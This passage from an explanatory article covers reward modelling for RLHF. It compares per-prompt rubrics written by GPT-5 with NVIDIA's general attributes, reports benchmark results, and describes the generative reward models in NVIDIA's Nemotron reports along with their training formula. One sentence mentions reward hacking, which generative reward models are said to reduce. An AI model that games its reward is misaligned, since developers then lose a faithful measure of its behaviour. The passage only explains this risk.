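| Author | NVIDIA's team, once for all prompts | GPT-5, once for each prompt |
| Content | Five general attributes | Specific requirements of the prompt |
| Scale | 0 to 4, with a description of each level | Yes, part or no |
| Grader | Three to five people | An AI model |
| Weights | Chosen by developers after rating | Chosen by GPT-5 before grading |

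A per-prompt rubric can settle conflicts that general attributes leave open. If a user asks for a table of planetary distances, the rubric can specify how much the table format matters compared with accurate figures. But an error in the rubric affects the score of every response to that prompt, and GPT-5 may leave out something the user cares about.

Scores from per-prompt rubrics are also harder to compare between prompts. A rubric score of 0.8 means a response met most of the criteria on the list for its prompt, and some lists are more demanding than others, which creates a new kind of prompt offset. The overall score uses the same scale for every prompt, which may reduce the problem. The offset does no harm in the team's reinforcement learning because it compares responses to the same prompt.

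Weng and colleagues first tested whether the system improves a grader's accuracy. They compared each grader's results on its own with its results as part of the full system:

| Grader | RewardBench 2, alone | RewardBench 2, full system | RM-Bench, alone | RM-Bench, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.3 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.0 | 85.1 | 87.5 | 91.1 |

The weaker grader gained most, especially at judging precise instructions, where its score rose from 34.4 to 53.8. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-5's knowledge, since GPT-5 wrote the criteria. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on preferences scored about the same as the better system, with 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and 92.8 on RM-Bench. It also doesn't need a separate judgment for each criterion.

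The team then used the rewards to train four language models on 13,000 prompts. Each model's average score on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. AI judges grade three of the benchmarks. The other two, IFEval and IFBench, use code to check whether a response follows instructions, and their scores rose by 2.1 to 12.1 points. These two results are more objective, but the code checks used in training directly reward the same skill. All these gains are over the starting models, not over models trained against a preference-trained reward model.

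### What developers now use

NVIDIA's recent recipes combine absolute scores with comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. NVIDIA built it from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open-weight model. The reward model reads two responses to the same prompt, describes their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

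NVIDIA trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how close its scores are to the labels:

$$R = -10\,I - |p_1 - g_1| - |p_2 - g_2| - |p_r - g_r|$$

The model's scores for the two responses are $p_1$ and $p_2$, its ranking is $p_r$, and the corresponding labels are $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_r$. $I$ is 1 if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. If the labels are scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, and the model outputs scores of 5 and 2 and a ranking of 1, its reward is −2. Training therefore uses both absolute ratings and preferences.

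The human data came from HelpSteer3 and a "commercially-friendly subset" of the Arena 140K votes. NVIDIA added synthetic safety data.

The reward model gives each response in the circle of 16 two helpfulness scores, one from each of its comparisons, and their average is the response's basic reward. The ranking affects the reward only when two compared responses have equal scores. If both score 4 and the ranking is 2, the scores become 5.5 and 2.5. Most of the reward therefore comes from absolute scores, although the model sees another response when it assigns them, much as HelpSteer2's annotators did.

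The report uses a generative model because recent studies found that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. This advantage may depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models that return only a number did better than generative models at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Generative models are also slower to run because they have to write text before they give a score, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

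NVIDIA's later reports keep this kind of reward model but use it in different ways:

- *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same training data and base model for its reward model, but compares every pair of responses to each prompt.
- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains on verifiable rewards and software engineering first. RLHF comes afterwards as a separate stage to improve instruction-following and the general quality of conversations.
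- *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses a generative reward model to pick the best of several candidate responses for its chat fine-tuning data.
- *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reuses the Nemotron 3 Ultra reward model for RLHF.

Developers also pay experts to create tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of training. It tests five datasets of expert-built tasks from the data company Surge AI. The tasks cover software engineering, complex instructions, tool use, charts and business documents. Training on the software tasks alone raised Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%.
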